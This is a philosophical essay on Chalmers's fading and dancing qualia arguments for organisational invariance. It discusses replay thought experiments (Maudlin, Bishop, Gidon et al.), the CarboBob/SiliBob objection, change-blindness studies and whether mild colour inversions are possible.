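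If the final system is conscious, a set of 86 billion clocks that have no effect on one another can have the experience of enjoying a basketball game. This doesn't contradict organisational invariance, but it would suggest that experience depends on which neurons fire and when, rather than on how they are organised, as Chalmers thought.

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, follow up this second answer with a thought experiment about living neurons. They start from Zuboff's 1981 story of a brain whose neurons end up scattered across the universe. They imagine recording a participant's brain while she sees a green light, then using electrodes to force every neuron to repeat its recorded activity. Next they block all the synapses, which doesn't change the firing because the electrodes already control it. Finally they cut out the visual cortex, and keep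 cutting until the neurons lie scattered. Anyone who thinks the participant still sees green during the first replay needs a reason to deny it at a later step.

Some theories identify a point at which experience would stop. If experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, scattering the neurons may end it. Integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on a system's power to affect itself, implies that experience stops as soon as the electrodes take over. Gidon and colleagues find no such point in global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. That conclusion seems hasty, because broadcasting requires receivers that respond to what they receive, and the replayed neurons don't respond to each other. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, answers Zuboff in a similar way. He argues that once neuron B would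 fire whatever neuron A did, the brain is no longer running its program, so a computational theory of mind gives no reason to think the scattered neurons have experience.

### Maudlin's laziest machine

Maudlin has a different objection to the computational theory. He asks how little a machine could do while still running a program that supposedly produces, say, a toothache.

Maudlin starts with Klara, a huge clockwork computer that stores data in water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. He works out which troughs Klara visits during one particular run and lines them up in that order. Where Klara visits the same trough twice, he puts two troughs in the row and joins them with a pipe. A simple mechanical arm with a hose can then travel along the row, filling and emptying the troughs just as Klara would. The arm works like a recording, since it does the same thing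 whatever the troughs contain.

Maudlin then restores the missing responses. Beside each trough he places a copy of Klara, stopped at the corresponding step by a block of wood between her gears. If the water in a trough is not at the recorded level, a float pulls a chain that removes the block. That copy takes over and the arm stops. The whole machine, called Olympia, now does what the program requires for any data. But during the recorded run no float moves, and every copy of Klara stands still.

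A computationalist has to say that Olympia has a toothache and that the arm alone doesn't, although exactly the same things happen in both cases. Maudlin finds this unacceptable, because he thinks that what someone experiences at a given time depends only on physical activity at that time. He also describes cases that differ even less. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each idle copy, where it touches nothing but would jam the gears if they started to turn. Olympia then no longer runs the program, so on the computationalist's view the toothache should be gone. If the chains slowly rust instead, the toothache should disappear on the day they become so weak that they would snap if a float pulled them.

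A computationalist might say that the activity is different because different things would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin replies with the example of a pinball machine. Removing pins that the ball never comes near would change the ball's path on other shots, but nothing about this shot. He also imagines two complete recordings of a person's brain, made before and after one unused synapse is cut, that match spike for spike. He thinks the person surely had the same experience both times.

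*Conscious Computations*, a reply to Maudlin, argues that he confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Maudlin himself takes Olympia to show only that running a program isn't enough for experience. He allows that a silicon brain might be conscious, because its parts still make one another fire, and says Olympia does not share the brain's structure at that level. She is therefore not one of Chalmers's functional isomorphs.

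However, the same trick works with neurons. Suppose that each recorded device in Dave's head also contains one of Chalmers's chips, switched off, and a detector that would switch it on if the incoming signals ever departed from the recording. Each device would now respond to every possible input as the old neuron would have, and Chalmers allows a replacement to work in any way inside. So this brain is a functional isomorph of Dave's original brain, and organisational invariance implies that it has his experience. If the surgeons take out the 86 billion chips and leave the detectors, the principle no longer implies this, even though the chips had never switched on and nothing else has changed.

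### Bishop's robot

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses the fading argument against Chalmers. A robot runs a program that copies the fine-grained functional organisation of a conscious system. The robot looks at a red square the whole time and keeps reporting the colour. Because its input never changes, the program takes only one option at each branch. Engineers delete the unused options one by one until the robot can only go through a fixed sequence of states.

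Each robot in this series differs from the one before only by a piece of program that neither of them runs. If the first robot sees a bright red and the last sees nothing, deleting at least one of these pieces must have affected the robot's experience. Bishop finds that implausible and concludes that the last robot has the same experience as the first.

He then uses an argument from Hilary Putnam to extend the conclusion to almost everything. Suppose the robot's states run *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃, *q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃, and a car's milometer counts from 1 to 6. If 1 and 4 stand for *q*₁, 2 and 5 for *q*₂, and 3 and 6 for *q*₃, the milometer goes through the same sequence. A rock also passes through a series of different physical states, which can be labelled in a similar way. If the last robot is conscious just because of its sequence of states, so are the milometer and the rock. Bishop, who had discussed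 the same ideas in *Dancing with pixies* (2002), takes this to refute functionalism.

The step to the milometer is weaker than the deletions. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) requires a system's computational states to be real distinctions that affect how it behaves, not groupings an observer has chosen. Calling 1 and 4 the same state makes no difference to how the milometer behaves. Someone could therefore think that the last robot is conscious, or that 86 billion devices firing in the right places are, without thinking that a rock is.

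Kanai and Ma also require a system to match a computation on other inputs, not just during one recorded run. Otherwise, they argue, it is too easy to find a computation in anything. This is a good reason to define computation partly by how a system would respond to inputs it doesn't receive, but it doesn't explain why an experience such as a toothache should depend on those responses.

### Disabling a part that is not in use

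Bishop and Maudlin both assume that parts that do nothing can't affect experience. Bartlett, in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience*, finds this assumption appealing but doubts that it will persuade a functionalist. He discusses Michael Antony's 1994 example, in which Sam's brain has just entered the state that normally amounts to pain, and a signal is travelling to the region that would plan a trip to the medicine cabinet. When the signal is halfway there, someone disables the planning region. The activity in Sam's pain region can no longer lead to a plan. If being able to lead to one is part of what makes the activity pain, the pain should stop immediately, before the signal arrives.

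Antony says that Sam's pain can't stop, because the planning region wasn't doing anything. A functionalist can reply that the region's readiness was part of what made Sam's state a pain. Bartlett calls this a stalemate and tries to break it with another principle: if a person is attending to an experience, a change in it will immediately change how they are disposed to think, feel or act.

Suppose Sam is grimacing. The planning region plays no part in causing this, just as a car's wheels play no part in turning on its brake lights, so disabling the region won't immediately stop the grimace. But if the pain had stopped, the grimace very probably would have stopped too, so Bartlett infers that Sam is still in pain. He thinks a similar argument would work for other dispositions and other experiences, and concludes that no functional role is necessary for any experience.

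This is awkward for functionalists, because Bartlett's principle is close to the ones Chalmers uses against unnoticed changes. They can answer that the grimace continues because the neurons that cause it are still active, even though those neurons no longer constitute a pain. Bartlett objects that experience would then stop influencing behaviour in case after case, without any explanation. But even if he is right, organisational invariance can still hold, since it doesn't make functional organisation necessary for experience. In his scenario, the neurons in Sam's pain region also still work and affect one another, so his argument doesn't establish that a completely recorded brain would be conscious.

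### Equipment that never has to act

A brain driven by a recording would no longer respond to other inputs, and its neurons no longer cause one another to fire. A functionalist could say that this second loss is why the experience disappears. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, devised a case that rules out this explanation.

The simulation had five connected neurons with two inputs. A green light turned on both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while a red or blue light turned on one input and made only one neuron fire. Each neuron was then given a simulated amplifier, which compared the neuron's voltage with a recording made under green light and injected current only if the two differed. When the light was red, the amplifiers supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When the light was green, the amplifiers injected no current.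 The neurons made each other fire as usual, but the amplifiers would have corrected any departure from the recording.

Gidon and colleagues conclude that, on a computational view, switching on equipment that does nothing can change or end an experience. But Chalmers can treat the current from the amplifiers as an input from outside. Each neuron in Dave's brain still depends on its neighbours and its inputs exactly as before, just as a vase is still fragile when bubble wrap keeps it from breaking. The brain inside the equipment is therefore still a functional isomorph of Dave's.

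Gidon and colleagues reply that the amplifiers count as part of the system because they change which states it can reach. That is true of the brain and amplifiers together, but the brain can still have an organisation of its own. According to Bartlett, Antony rejects the comparison with a vase in Sam's case, but Sam's planning region is out of order, whereas all of Dave's neurons still work. Appealing to the brain's own organisation doesn't help Chalmers with the recorded devices, because they have replaced the neurons instead of surrounding them.

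### Chalmers's reply to Bishop

In a brief reply to Bishop, Chalmers said it wasn't obvious how the gradual deletions would work in a system with many interacting parts, but he granted that something like them was possible. They would turn a system that can respond to different circumstances into a "wind-up" system that can only go through one run. Chalmers thinks this would plausibly destroy its beliefs and other cognitive states bit by bit. The fading argument requires those states to survive, so it doesn't apply to Bishop's robots.

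Bishop had tried to answer a version of this reply in advance. Suppose the link between the first robot's camera and its image store breaks, leaving an image of a red square in the store. The robot will now report red whatever is in front of it. But its program is unchanged and is reading the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. Bishop concludes that losing sensitivity to input does not by itself change the robot's experience.

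Chalmers replies that the robot's *cognitive processes* could still have gone differently, and that this is what matters. He compares an ordinary person, a blind person, and a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states. He finds it most plausible that the first two are conscious and the humanoid isn't.

He admits that it may be hard to see how unused responses could affect consciousness. But he says it is hard to see how *any* physical property could affect it. If the connection between the physical world and experience is contingent, as he believes, the relevant properties might include what a system is disposed to do as well as what it is doing.

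### The patients in between

Chalmers is right that if Dave's mouth would have produced the words "what a bright red" no matter what was going on in the rest of his head, the words don't express a judgment. So experience could fade along the recorded series without anyone being as mistaken as Joe. Chalmers can therefore accept fading in this series and still reject it in the silicon one.

But it matters which neurons the surgeons replace first. If they start with the whole visual cortex, Dave is in much the same position as when he had a look-up table there. The neurons that form his judgments still work and receive exactly the signals they would have received otherwise, so his beliefs are as secure as those of the robot with the broken camera link. Chalmers has to either say that Dave still sees the bright uniforms, though no part of his visual cortex is responding to anything, or give up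 the premise about introspection.

When the surgeons reach the neurons that form judgments, Dave starts to lose his beliefs. The premise about introspection then implies nothing about his experience, because it rules out only false beliefs, and a creature can have experiences without beliefs about them. Chalmers's reply therefore stops Bishop from proving that the fully recorded brain is conscious, but it isn't an argument that the brain is not conscious. To support that conclusion, Chalmers relies on how implausible it seems that a wind-up humanoid has experiences.

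The idle chips remain a problem for Chalmers. Suppose the surgeons fit the recorded devices with chips again, restoring the full functional organisation of Dave's brain, and then disconnect all the chips for five seconds midway through the run. If Chalmers is right about the humanoid, Dave's beliefs and experience stop for those five seconds and then return. Dave would later remember those seconds as if he had experienced them, because the firing is the same throughout. His experience would have stopped because the surgeons disconnected chips that would have done nothing even if connected.

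## A switch between two visual circuits: whether the change would be noticed

The dancing qualia argument also includes an idle circuit. Dave sits at his desk looking at a red apple, with a silicon copy of a small part of his visual cortex installed as a backup. Chalmers says the spare makes no difference.

When a surgeon flips the switch, the silicon circuit's outgoing connections replace the neural circuit's. By assumption, the apple now looks blue to Dave, but he still calls it red and, if asked, says that nothing has changed.

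### Why Dave reports no change

A simple change detector has three parts. A visual circuit sends a 1 when something red is on the desk and a 0 when something blue is. A store holds the previous signal, and a comparer reports a change whenever the new signal differs from it.

| On the desk | Circuit in use | New signal | Stored signal | Comparer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red apple | Neurons | 1 | 1 | Silent |
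| Red apple | Silicon | 1 | 1 | Silent |
| Blue ball | Silicon | 0 | 1 | Reports a change |
| Blue ball | Neurons | 0 | 0 | Silent |

The comparer responds when someone swaps the apple for a ball, but not when the surgeon flips the switch, because the two circuits send the same signal. Dave's brain makes far more comparisons, some of which can startle him or draw his attention, but they all depend on signals too. If the flip made Dave even flinch, the surgeon would have installed the wrong chip, because the two circuits would differ in function.

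Chalmers says that someone could in principle perform this experiment on him, but that it would be pointless because everyone knows he would report a constant shade of red. He adds that he would come away even more convinced that functional organisation determines qualia, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. But his report would be no more informative than Joe's praise of the uniforms, since he would make it whether or not his qualia changed. The argument therefore has to rest on D6, the premise that a rational subject who is paying attention would notice a change that large.

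### Whether our own colours are dancing now

Chalmers raises a further problem for anyone who gives up D6. The molecules in a brain constantly move about and get replaced. Evolution presumably keeps the functional properties of neurons fairly steady, because survival depends on them, but there is no selection pressure to keep their other properties steady. If experience depended on those other properties, everyone's colour experiences might be dancing all the time. Chalmers thinks people dismiss this possibility because they assume they would notice. Someone who accepts that Dave's experiences dance without his noticing can't dismiss it for that reason.

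A biological theorist might distinguish molecular turnover in the brain from replacement with silicon chips by comparing experience with water. A glass still contains water after every molecule in it has been replaced by another molecule of H₂O, and molecular turnover would be like that. Putting in silicon chips would be like filling the glass with silicone oil. For example, if experience depends on the alternation of electrical and chemical signals, as Block has suggested, it does not matter which particular molecules carry the signals. Evolution has preserved that alternation because neurons use it to function, even if evolution never selected for any particular experience.

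So Chalmers is too quick to say that the only principled place to draw a line is at the functional level. His worry has more force against people who think that silicon might invert colours but don't know which property of neurons makes apples look red. They can't say whether that property stays the same from one minute to the next, so they have less reason to trust that the colours they experience stay the same.

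### CarboBob and SiliBob

Van Heuveln and colleagues deny that flipping the switch makes anyone's colour experience change back and forth. They call their subject Bob and distinguish two physical systems. CarboBob is Bob's body and brain with the neural visual cortex in use, and SiliBob is the same body and remaining brain tissue with the silicon cortex in use. Flipping the switch disconnects one system and connects the other.

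Van Heuveln and colleagues think that Chalmers moves from a change of experience to an experience of change without arguing for that step. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so there is a change of experience, but neither of them need experience the change. If one person looks at a tomato and then another looks at a plum, nobody has seen anything turn from red to purple.

They suspect that Chalmers's wording hides the gap. He writes about what happens before "my" eyes, and in an early paper he described the colours as dancing before the system's "inner eye". This suggests that the unchanged part of the brain watches whatever the visual cortex sends it. But the rest of Bob's brain does not see anything by itself. The whole system does the seeing, and the visual cortex is part of that system.

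One could reply that CarboBob and SiliBob are the same person. Van Heuveln and colleagues advise against arguing over this, because counting individuals by their physical makeup and counting them by their functional organisation are equally reasonable, and either choice settles the dispute in advance. Their "Crucial Question" is instead whether the newly connected system experiences any change when the switch flips. They think Chalmers needs the answer to be yes, but that the answer is no.

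The Crucial Question has two readings. If experiencing a change means noticing it, Chalmers also answers no. This is premise D5, and it is why the case seems absurd to him. If it means having first one experience and then another, the answer depends on whether a single subject has both. In his reply, Chalmers accepted that he needs a single subject on the second reading, and said he had kept the switched circuit small for this reason. Replacing a bit of visual cortex does not seem enough to create a new person, and if a tenth of the brain is too much, the surgeons can use a twentieth.

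This is a good reply. Suppose Dave has a headache and is listening to a clock when the surgeon flips the switch. Neither experience depends on the visual circuit. Yet if the flip brings in a new subject, the headache now belongs to somebody else, who will hear the tock after Dave heard the tick. William Greenberg, who made much the same objection as van Heuveln and colleagues in 1998, pointed out that a *sense* of being the same person doesn't prove that one is the same person. Chalmers agreed, since the sense would also survive the replacement of three-quarters of the brain, when the person might not. But he thinks a small replacement preserves both the person and the sense.

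### Replacing the whole brain at once

Van Heuveln and colleagues also describe a version without a shared brain. Each flip of the switch instantly copies Bob's entire brain from neurons into silicon, or from silicon back into neurons, and discards the old brain.

SiliBob could have come into existence in exactly this state without any CarboBob before him, and he would have had the same apparent memories and the same experience of a blue apple. So CarboBob's existence a moment earlier makes no difference to SiliBob's experience, and SiliBob has no reason to be surprised by the apple's colour. He also does not exclaim that he has just become conscious. Van Heuveln and colleagues then have the switch replace Bob's body too, for readers who still picture somebody inside him watching the colours change.

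They think the same answer must hold for the original switch, because replacing the whole brain would change visual experience only if replacing the visual cortex would. But Bob may survive one replacement and not the other. Chalmers chose a small circuit to avoid cases like the whole-brain version.

Van Heuveln and colleagues combine these ideas into a more exact argument. Any experience SiliBob has of a change must correspond to one of his physical states. His physical state is the same as it would have been if the silicon cortex had always been in use. In that case he would not have noticed a change, so he does not notice one now. This reasoning seems right, but its conclusion is just D5. It explains why Bob doesn't notice the change, whereas according to D6 he would have to notice it if the experiences were his. So for anyone who thinks Bob survives the flip, most of the objection only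 restates the strange result.

### Remembered colours

Van Heuveln and colleagues' argument about memory is stronger. To notice that an apple has changed colour, Bob has to compare how it looks now with how it looked before. They argue that his brain can store only physical traces, not the red experience itself for SiliBob to find, because on Chalmers's own view experiences are not physical states.

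They propose that people remember a visual experience by reactivating some of the mechanisms that produced it. These mechanisms are in the visual cortex, and SiliBob's visual cortex is silicon. When he recalls how the apple looked a moment ago, the silicon circuit rebuilds the experience as blue.

| | Apple looks | He remembers it looking | It actually looked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the flip to silicon | Blue | Blue | Red |
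| After the flip back to neurons | Red | Red | Blue |

Comparing a remembered colour with one seen after the switch is like comparing old and new photographs on a computer. The computer stores numbers, and the screen turns them into colours. If someone replaces the screen with one that has a blue tint, last year's photographs will look bluer too, so the comparison will not reveal the change.

This makes Bob's mistake much less bizarre. He is not confused about how the apple looks now, at least if by "red" he means the way apples look to him. He is wrong only about the past, and his conclusion is reasonable because his memory matches his present experience. Chalmers has accepted that people can't be certain even about the very recent past. When Noa Latham argued that we can be sure our experience has not just changed radically, Chalmers answered that we can be no surer of this than that the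 world did not begin a moment ago. He can still say that such a mistake is unlikely, but he would need a principle about memory to support this, and the evidence for that principle would come from people whose visual circuits had not changed between the experience and the memory.

The comparison with a screen also suggests a difficulty, because a person watching when the tint came on would see it happen. Dave is staring at the apple throughout the flip, so it is less natural to say that he has to *remember* how it looked a tenth of a second ago. Van Heuveln and colleagues can answer that seeing a change also requires the brain to retain what came just before, and that the circuit now in use does this. But if some of that information is retained elsewhere in the brain, Dave might have a red memory alongside a blue experience and still judge that they match.

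### Two halves of one apple

Zuboff's patient, who had a gadget in place of half his visual cortex, suggests a way to run the case without relying on memory. Suppose the surgeons fit the switch only to the colour circuit for the right half of Dave's visual field. He fixes his eyes on the middle of the apple. After the flip, the left half of the apple looks red to him and the right half looks blue, but he says it is the same colour all over.

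Dave now has both colours in front of him at once, so he does not have to recall anything. It also doesn't matter who was using his body a moment ago, because only the system with the silicon circuit makes the mistake. Dave's mistake is the reverse of Joe's about crimson and scarlet, since Dave denies a difference that is there.

A defender of inverted qualia could reply that Dave's experience would not divide in this way. Perhaps colour depends on the whole pattern of visual activity, as it might on Mogensen's holism, so that replacing half of the circuit changes the colour everywhere or nowhere. If it changes everywhere, Dave can again compare the new colour only with his memories. The argument from memory therefore protects inverted qualia only if it is combined with this kind of holism.

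Hawthorne, in *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, also describes people who compare the two sides of what they see, though for a different purpose. Fred and Twin Fred are physical duplicates. Someone tells each of them that the right side of their visual experience will change three or four times during the next five minutes, without their knowing when. This is a lie in Fred's case, and Fred sees an unbroken expanse of red, but it is true for Twin Fred, and the right side of his experience switches between red and blue.

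After two minutes, each man attends to the colour on the left and thinks that it is the same as itself. After three minutes, each compares left and right and judges, hesitantly, that the colours are the same. Both are correct, because Twin Fred's right side happens to be red at that moment. After four minutes, they compare the colours again and reach the same judgment, but only Fred is correct, because Twin Fred's right side is now blue.

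Hawthorne uses this against the theory that when someone attends to a colour experience and thinks about it, the content of the thought is simply the quality itself. On this theory, the men's first two thoughts have the same content, that red is red, even though the first is trivial and the second is risky enough to justify hesitation. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about names. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus, the evening star, is Phosphorus, the morning star. Hawthorne argues that philosophers who accept this complaint about names should also accept it about qualia if they think someone like Twin Fred is possible.

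Chalmers, one of his targets, replied that reasoning alone can still justify the second thought, even if Twin Fred isn't in a condition to do the reasoning. Chalmers compared Twin Fred with a man whose mind someone has arranged so that he sometimes thinks that 5 + 7 is 12 and sometimes that it is 14, and can't tell the difference. His thought that it is 12 does not become an empirical discovery just because he can't rely on it.

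Hawthorne does not claim that Twin Fred is possible, which he says is far from obvious. The case is also not a counterexample to D6, which is about what the laws of nature allow. Twin Fred's experience differs from that of an exact *physical* duplicate, and supposing this is much more extreme than supposing that experience differs between neurons and silicon. But the case does show that warning Dave would not help him. He might stare at the apple and worry that its colour was about to change, but he would worry in exactly the same way if the surgeon had left the switch alone.

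### From one subject to another

If D6 is true and Dave's experience stays the same through every flip, that is still a conclusion about one person, whereas organisational invariance applies to any two functional isomorphs, including separate beings. Michael Pelczar rejected a group of arguments for invariance on these grounds in *On an argument for functional invariance* (2008). He held that they show at most that two stages in the life of a single conscious being have the same experience if they have the same functional organisation.

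To extend his conclusion from Dave to Bill, Chalmers must also assume that the two have the same experience after the flip, when they differ only in an idle circuit. If Dave's experience has not changed, Bill's is then the same as Dave's was at the start. Pelczar himself makes a similar assumption when he argues from Blocky's brain to yours. The assumption is plausible, but it requires that present physical makeup be enough to determine experience.

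Someone who thinks that experience depends partly on history can reject the argument's conclusion. Chalmers gives the example of two physically identical people looking at the same thing. The one born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green, and the one born in the Northern Hemisphere sees red. No switch can test this, because flipping it does not change where Dave was born. Chalmers accepts that this is a loophole but finds the idea unattractive. A person's past normally affects their experience by leaving traces in the brain, but here it would have to affect the experience directly, years later.

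The switch also doesn't rule out that a circuit's speed affects which colours are experienced. If Bill's circuit runs a thousand times faster than Dave's neurons, the surgeons can't simply connect it to Dave's brain. They could slow it down first, and the argument would then apply to the slower circuit, but slowing it down might have changed the colours. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to invert colours when no other change that preserves functional organisation does. This seems reasonable for colour, though it is a judgment about which laws would be less arbitrary, and the switch provides no further support for it.

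### Changes that people miss

D6 applies only to a subject who is paying attention. Dave might be looking at the apple while the colour he sees in a red book at the edge of his vision switches back and forth. Chalmers admits that his argument does not rule this out. But he thinks that anyone who relied on it would end up with a very odd theory, on which the circuit's material affects the colour Dave sees in the book only while he is not attending to it.

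In his 1996 book, Chalmers mentioned experiments by Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark in which people failed to notice large changes in pictures they were looking at. In these experiments, reported in *To See or Not to See* (1997), an original picture and an altered one alternated on a screen. Each appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 80 milliseconds. People took about 11 seconds on average to find a change in a part of the scene of marginal interest, and about 5 seconds in a part of central interest. Without the blanks, they found the changes in about a second.

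The blanks matter because a sudden change normally produces a signal that draws attention to where it happened, and a blank screen masks that signal. This suggests that people are good at noticing changes partly because their brains produce this signal. In Dave's case, the switch doesn't produce one, even if the apple is at the centre of his attention.

People miss changes in real encounters as well as in pictures. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction*, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin (1998) had an experimenter stop pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people carrying a door then walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind the door. Eight of the 15 pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing that they were talking to a different man. They were attending to him in some sense,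 but presumably not to the features that had changed.

In a more recent experiment on colour, Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, gave people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. As people looked around lifelike scenes, the headset kept colour where they were looking and turned everything else grey. In the most extreme condition, less than 5 per cent of the display was in colour, and almost a third of people didn't notice the change. In a second study, people deliberately attended to the edges of their vision and still missed the loss of colour over a large part of their visual field.

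The people in the headsets may have had less colour in their experience to begin with than they thought, so the change in experience that they failed to notice may not have been a large one. In *Consciousness is not what it seems*, Frankish (2025) suggests an easy test, in which you fix your eyes on one point while a friend holds things up at the edge of your vision. You will find it hard to say what colour they are. Frankish thinks people believe that their vision is rich in detail all the way out because they can get the detail whenever they move their eyes.

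Functional organisation did not stay constant in any of these experiments in the way that Chalmers's case requires. Different light reached the eyes, and different signals travelled to the brain, whether or not the person came to a new judgment. So the experiments don't provide an example of two functional isomorphs with different experiences. They bear only on D6, and they mostly concern things that people were not attending to closely. A critic can use them to argue that noticing is less automatic than it seems, but it would be much more surprising if someone stared at an apple as it turned from red to blue and didn't notice.

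Schwitzgebel has a more direct objection to D6, which does not depend on attention. He compares the switch to the sceptic's story of a brain in a vat, which receives the same signals as a brain in a body and so can't detect the difference. Nobody thinks the brain's failure to notice makes the story incoherent or the brain irrational. The switch also keeps every signal the same, so we can't expect introspection to catch the change. Chalmers can answer that a vat is outside the mind, and that a person should be in closer touch with their own experience than with their surroundings. Many people share that conviction, but the switch is designed to test it, and we can't learn from observing ordinary brains whether it would hold in that case.

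### Why the fading argument may be stronger

Chalmers first ranked the dancing argument above the fading argument because the change in it is sudden and striking. He later reversed the ranking in a note to his 2010 book *The Character of Consciousness*, which Mogensen cites. The objections to the switch make the new ranking easy to defend, whether or not they were his reason for it.

Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, and he stays wrong for as long as he lives. One can see that he is mistaken without deciding whether he is the same person he was a moment ago or whether his memories of colour are accurate. The basic version of the switch raises both questions. The two-halves version avoids them, but only by making Dave wrong about his present experience too, and he is wrong about much less of it than Joe is.

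The suddenness of the change also matters less than Chalmers first supposed. In ordinary life, a sudden change is hard to miss because it sets off signals that attract attention. Without those signals, Dave is no more likely to notice a sudden change than one that takes a year. The evidence that people miss changes has no close parallel for fading, because a person who overlooks a grey patch at the edge of a scene is not wrong about every sound, colour and pain at once, as someone with fading qualia would be.

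Mogensen contrasts the dancing case with the possible gaps between frames of experience, because Dave remains conscious throughout the time his colours dance. Dave's failure to notice is therefore more puzzling than an unnoticed gap, but his error is still smaller than Joe's.

The fading qualia argument cannot replace the dancing qualia argument, however, because it does not rule out inverted qualia. Someone who accepts F6 and rejects D6 can therefore hold that silicon isomorphs are conscious while leaving open what colour experiences they have.

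## Dark red and slightly darker red: whether mild inversions are possible

Suppose Dave sees the apple on his desk as dark red, while his silicon isomorph sees it as a slightly darker red. Dave could tell the two shades apart if he saw them side by side. Surgeons divide the series of systems between Dave and the isomorph into ten steps and look for two adjacent systems whose experiences differ noticeably, so that they can install a switch that alternates between those experiences.

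Chalmers concedes that there may be nine shades between dark red and slightly darker red, each indistinguishable from the next. Replacing each tenth of the brain could then shift the colour by one unnoticeable step, and it would not be odd for Dave to miss a change that small. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility of mild inversions, which are differences between isomorphs small enough to consist of a few unnoticeable steps.

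### How large a difference can escape

The limit of 10*j* for ten stages generalizes to any number of stages. Let *D* be the total difference between the two systems' experiences, and let *j* again be the largest difference that Dave fails to notice. If the series has *n* equal stages, at least one of them must change the experience by *D*/*n* or more. If *D*/*n* is greater than *j*, that stage makes a noticeable difference and the surgeons can use it. So the argument fails to rule out an inversion only if *D* is at most *nj*.

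The table gives the smallest possible size of the largest stage.

| Total difference | *n* = 10 | *n* = 4 | *n* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12*j* | 1.2*j*, noticeable | 3*j*, noticeable | 12*j*, noticeable |
| 6*j* | 0.6*j*, may escape | 1.5*j*, noticeable | 6*j*, noticeable |
| 3*j* | 0.3*j*, may escape | 0.75*j*, may escape | 3*j*, noticeable |
| 0.5*j* | 0.05*j*, may escape | 0.125*j*, may escape | 0.5*j*, may escape |

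The arithmetic shows only that the change at each stage may escape notice. A difference of 6*j* comes to 0.6*j* per stage only if all ten stages contribute equally. If one of them contributes 4*j*, Dave could notice it. The surgeons can also choose which neurons to replace together, so they need to find only one tenth of the brain whose replacement makes a noticeable difference. A defender of mild inversions has to say that no tenth would do so, however the surgeons choose it.

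### How much of the brain the surgeons can switch

The surgeons could shrink the loophole by switching a larger piece. If they switched the whole brain at once, *n* would be 1 and only differences of *j* or less would go unnoticed. But the person looking at the apple after the switch might then be a new person, with no earlier experience to compare. Chalmers thinks the surgeons might be able to switch as much as 20 or 25 per cent of the brain without this problem. That would still leave room for inversions made of four or five unnoticeable steps.

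The percentage of the brain replaced is a crude measure of the threat to identity. About four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and few people would think that replacing it had replaced Dave. The function of the replaced part matters more than its size. This helps Chalmers, because the part he needs to replace is the one responsible for colour vision.

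He thinks it very unlikely that experience depends equally on all parts of the brain. If colour experience depends largely on a small area of the visual cortex, the surgeons can connect that whole area to the switch. All of the difference in colour then falls within one stage, which gives the result for *n* = 1 without threatening anyone's identity. Dave would be able to notice any inversion larger than *j*.

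There is some evidence for the assumption. Damage to a small region on the underside of the brain can remove a person's colour vision while leaving much of the rest of their sight. This shows that colour vision needs the region, but not that the region alone determines which colours a person experiences. A holist might say that the shade depends on how much of the whole brain is silicon. Replacing the colour area would then make the apple look only slightly darker, and the rest of the change would come as the surgeons replaced other areas. This position is coherent, but it implies that putting chips in the parts of Dave's brain that control his feet would change how an apple looks to him, even though those chips send exactly the same signals as the neurons they replaced.

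So the small area closes most of the loophole for anyone who is not a holist of this kind. It can't close all of it, because Dave can't notice a difference of *j* or less, however the surgeons divide the brain. Organisational invariance requires isomorphs to have qualitatively identical experiences, and the switch can't show that their experiences match more closely than Dave can tell.

### Slow drift from red to blue

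Unnoticeable changes in colour can add up to a change of any size if there are enough of them. Suppose that red and blue are 100 just-noticeable differences apart (an invented figure), and that surgeons replace Dave's neurons in 1,000 operations, each of which shifts the colour of his apple by a tenth of a just-noticeable difference. No single operation makes a noticeable difference, but after the last one the apple looks blue to him, and he still calls it red.

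This doesn't extend the loophole to full inversions. The surgeons can build the result of 100 consecutive operations into one backup circuit, so that flipping the switch changes the colour by 10*j* at once. Anyone who accepts D6, the premise that an attentive subject would notice a large change, must conclude that the drift can't happen either, even though each step seems unobjectionable.

The drift does show why Chalmers needs the switch. Without it, he would have to assume that a person would notice a large change in experience however slowly it happened, but people often miss slow changes. *Memory representations during slow change blindness* describes experiments in which people saw pictures with a large central area that gradually changed colour. The change is obvious when it happens quickly, but people rarely notice it when it takes 16 seconds, even though the area includes the point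 they are looking at. *Slow change blindness from serial dependence* reports that attentive people also miss gradual changes in the expression or age of a face.

The second of these studies proposes that people see a slowly changing object as closer to its earlier appearance than it really is. If so, the viewers' experience lags behind the picture and changes less than the picture does. But the colour they experience still changes, so at least part of what they miss is presumably a change in their own experience.

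The slow and fast versions of the picture begin and end with the same colours, so the size of the change can't explain why one of them is obvious. A critic can use this against D6, since the flip doesn't set off the signals that normally draw attention to a sudden change.

Chalmers can reply that people in the experiments can discover their mistake in a way that Dave can't. If someone shows them the first and last pictures together, they see at once that the colours differ. The same comparison wouldn't help Dave, because after the drift, the apple and a photograph he took of it before the first operation both look blue to him. The experiments show that people do miss large changes, but not that any change would go unnoticed under all conditions.

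### Whether unnoticeable differences are real

The stage arithmetic assumes that an unnoticeable difference is still a real difference in experience. One might object that an experience is just how things seem to a person. If two shades seem the same to Dave, his experiences of them are the same, so none of the ten stages changes his experience. The ten stages together would then add up to no change, and mild inversions would be incoherent.

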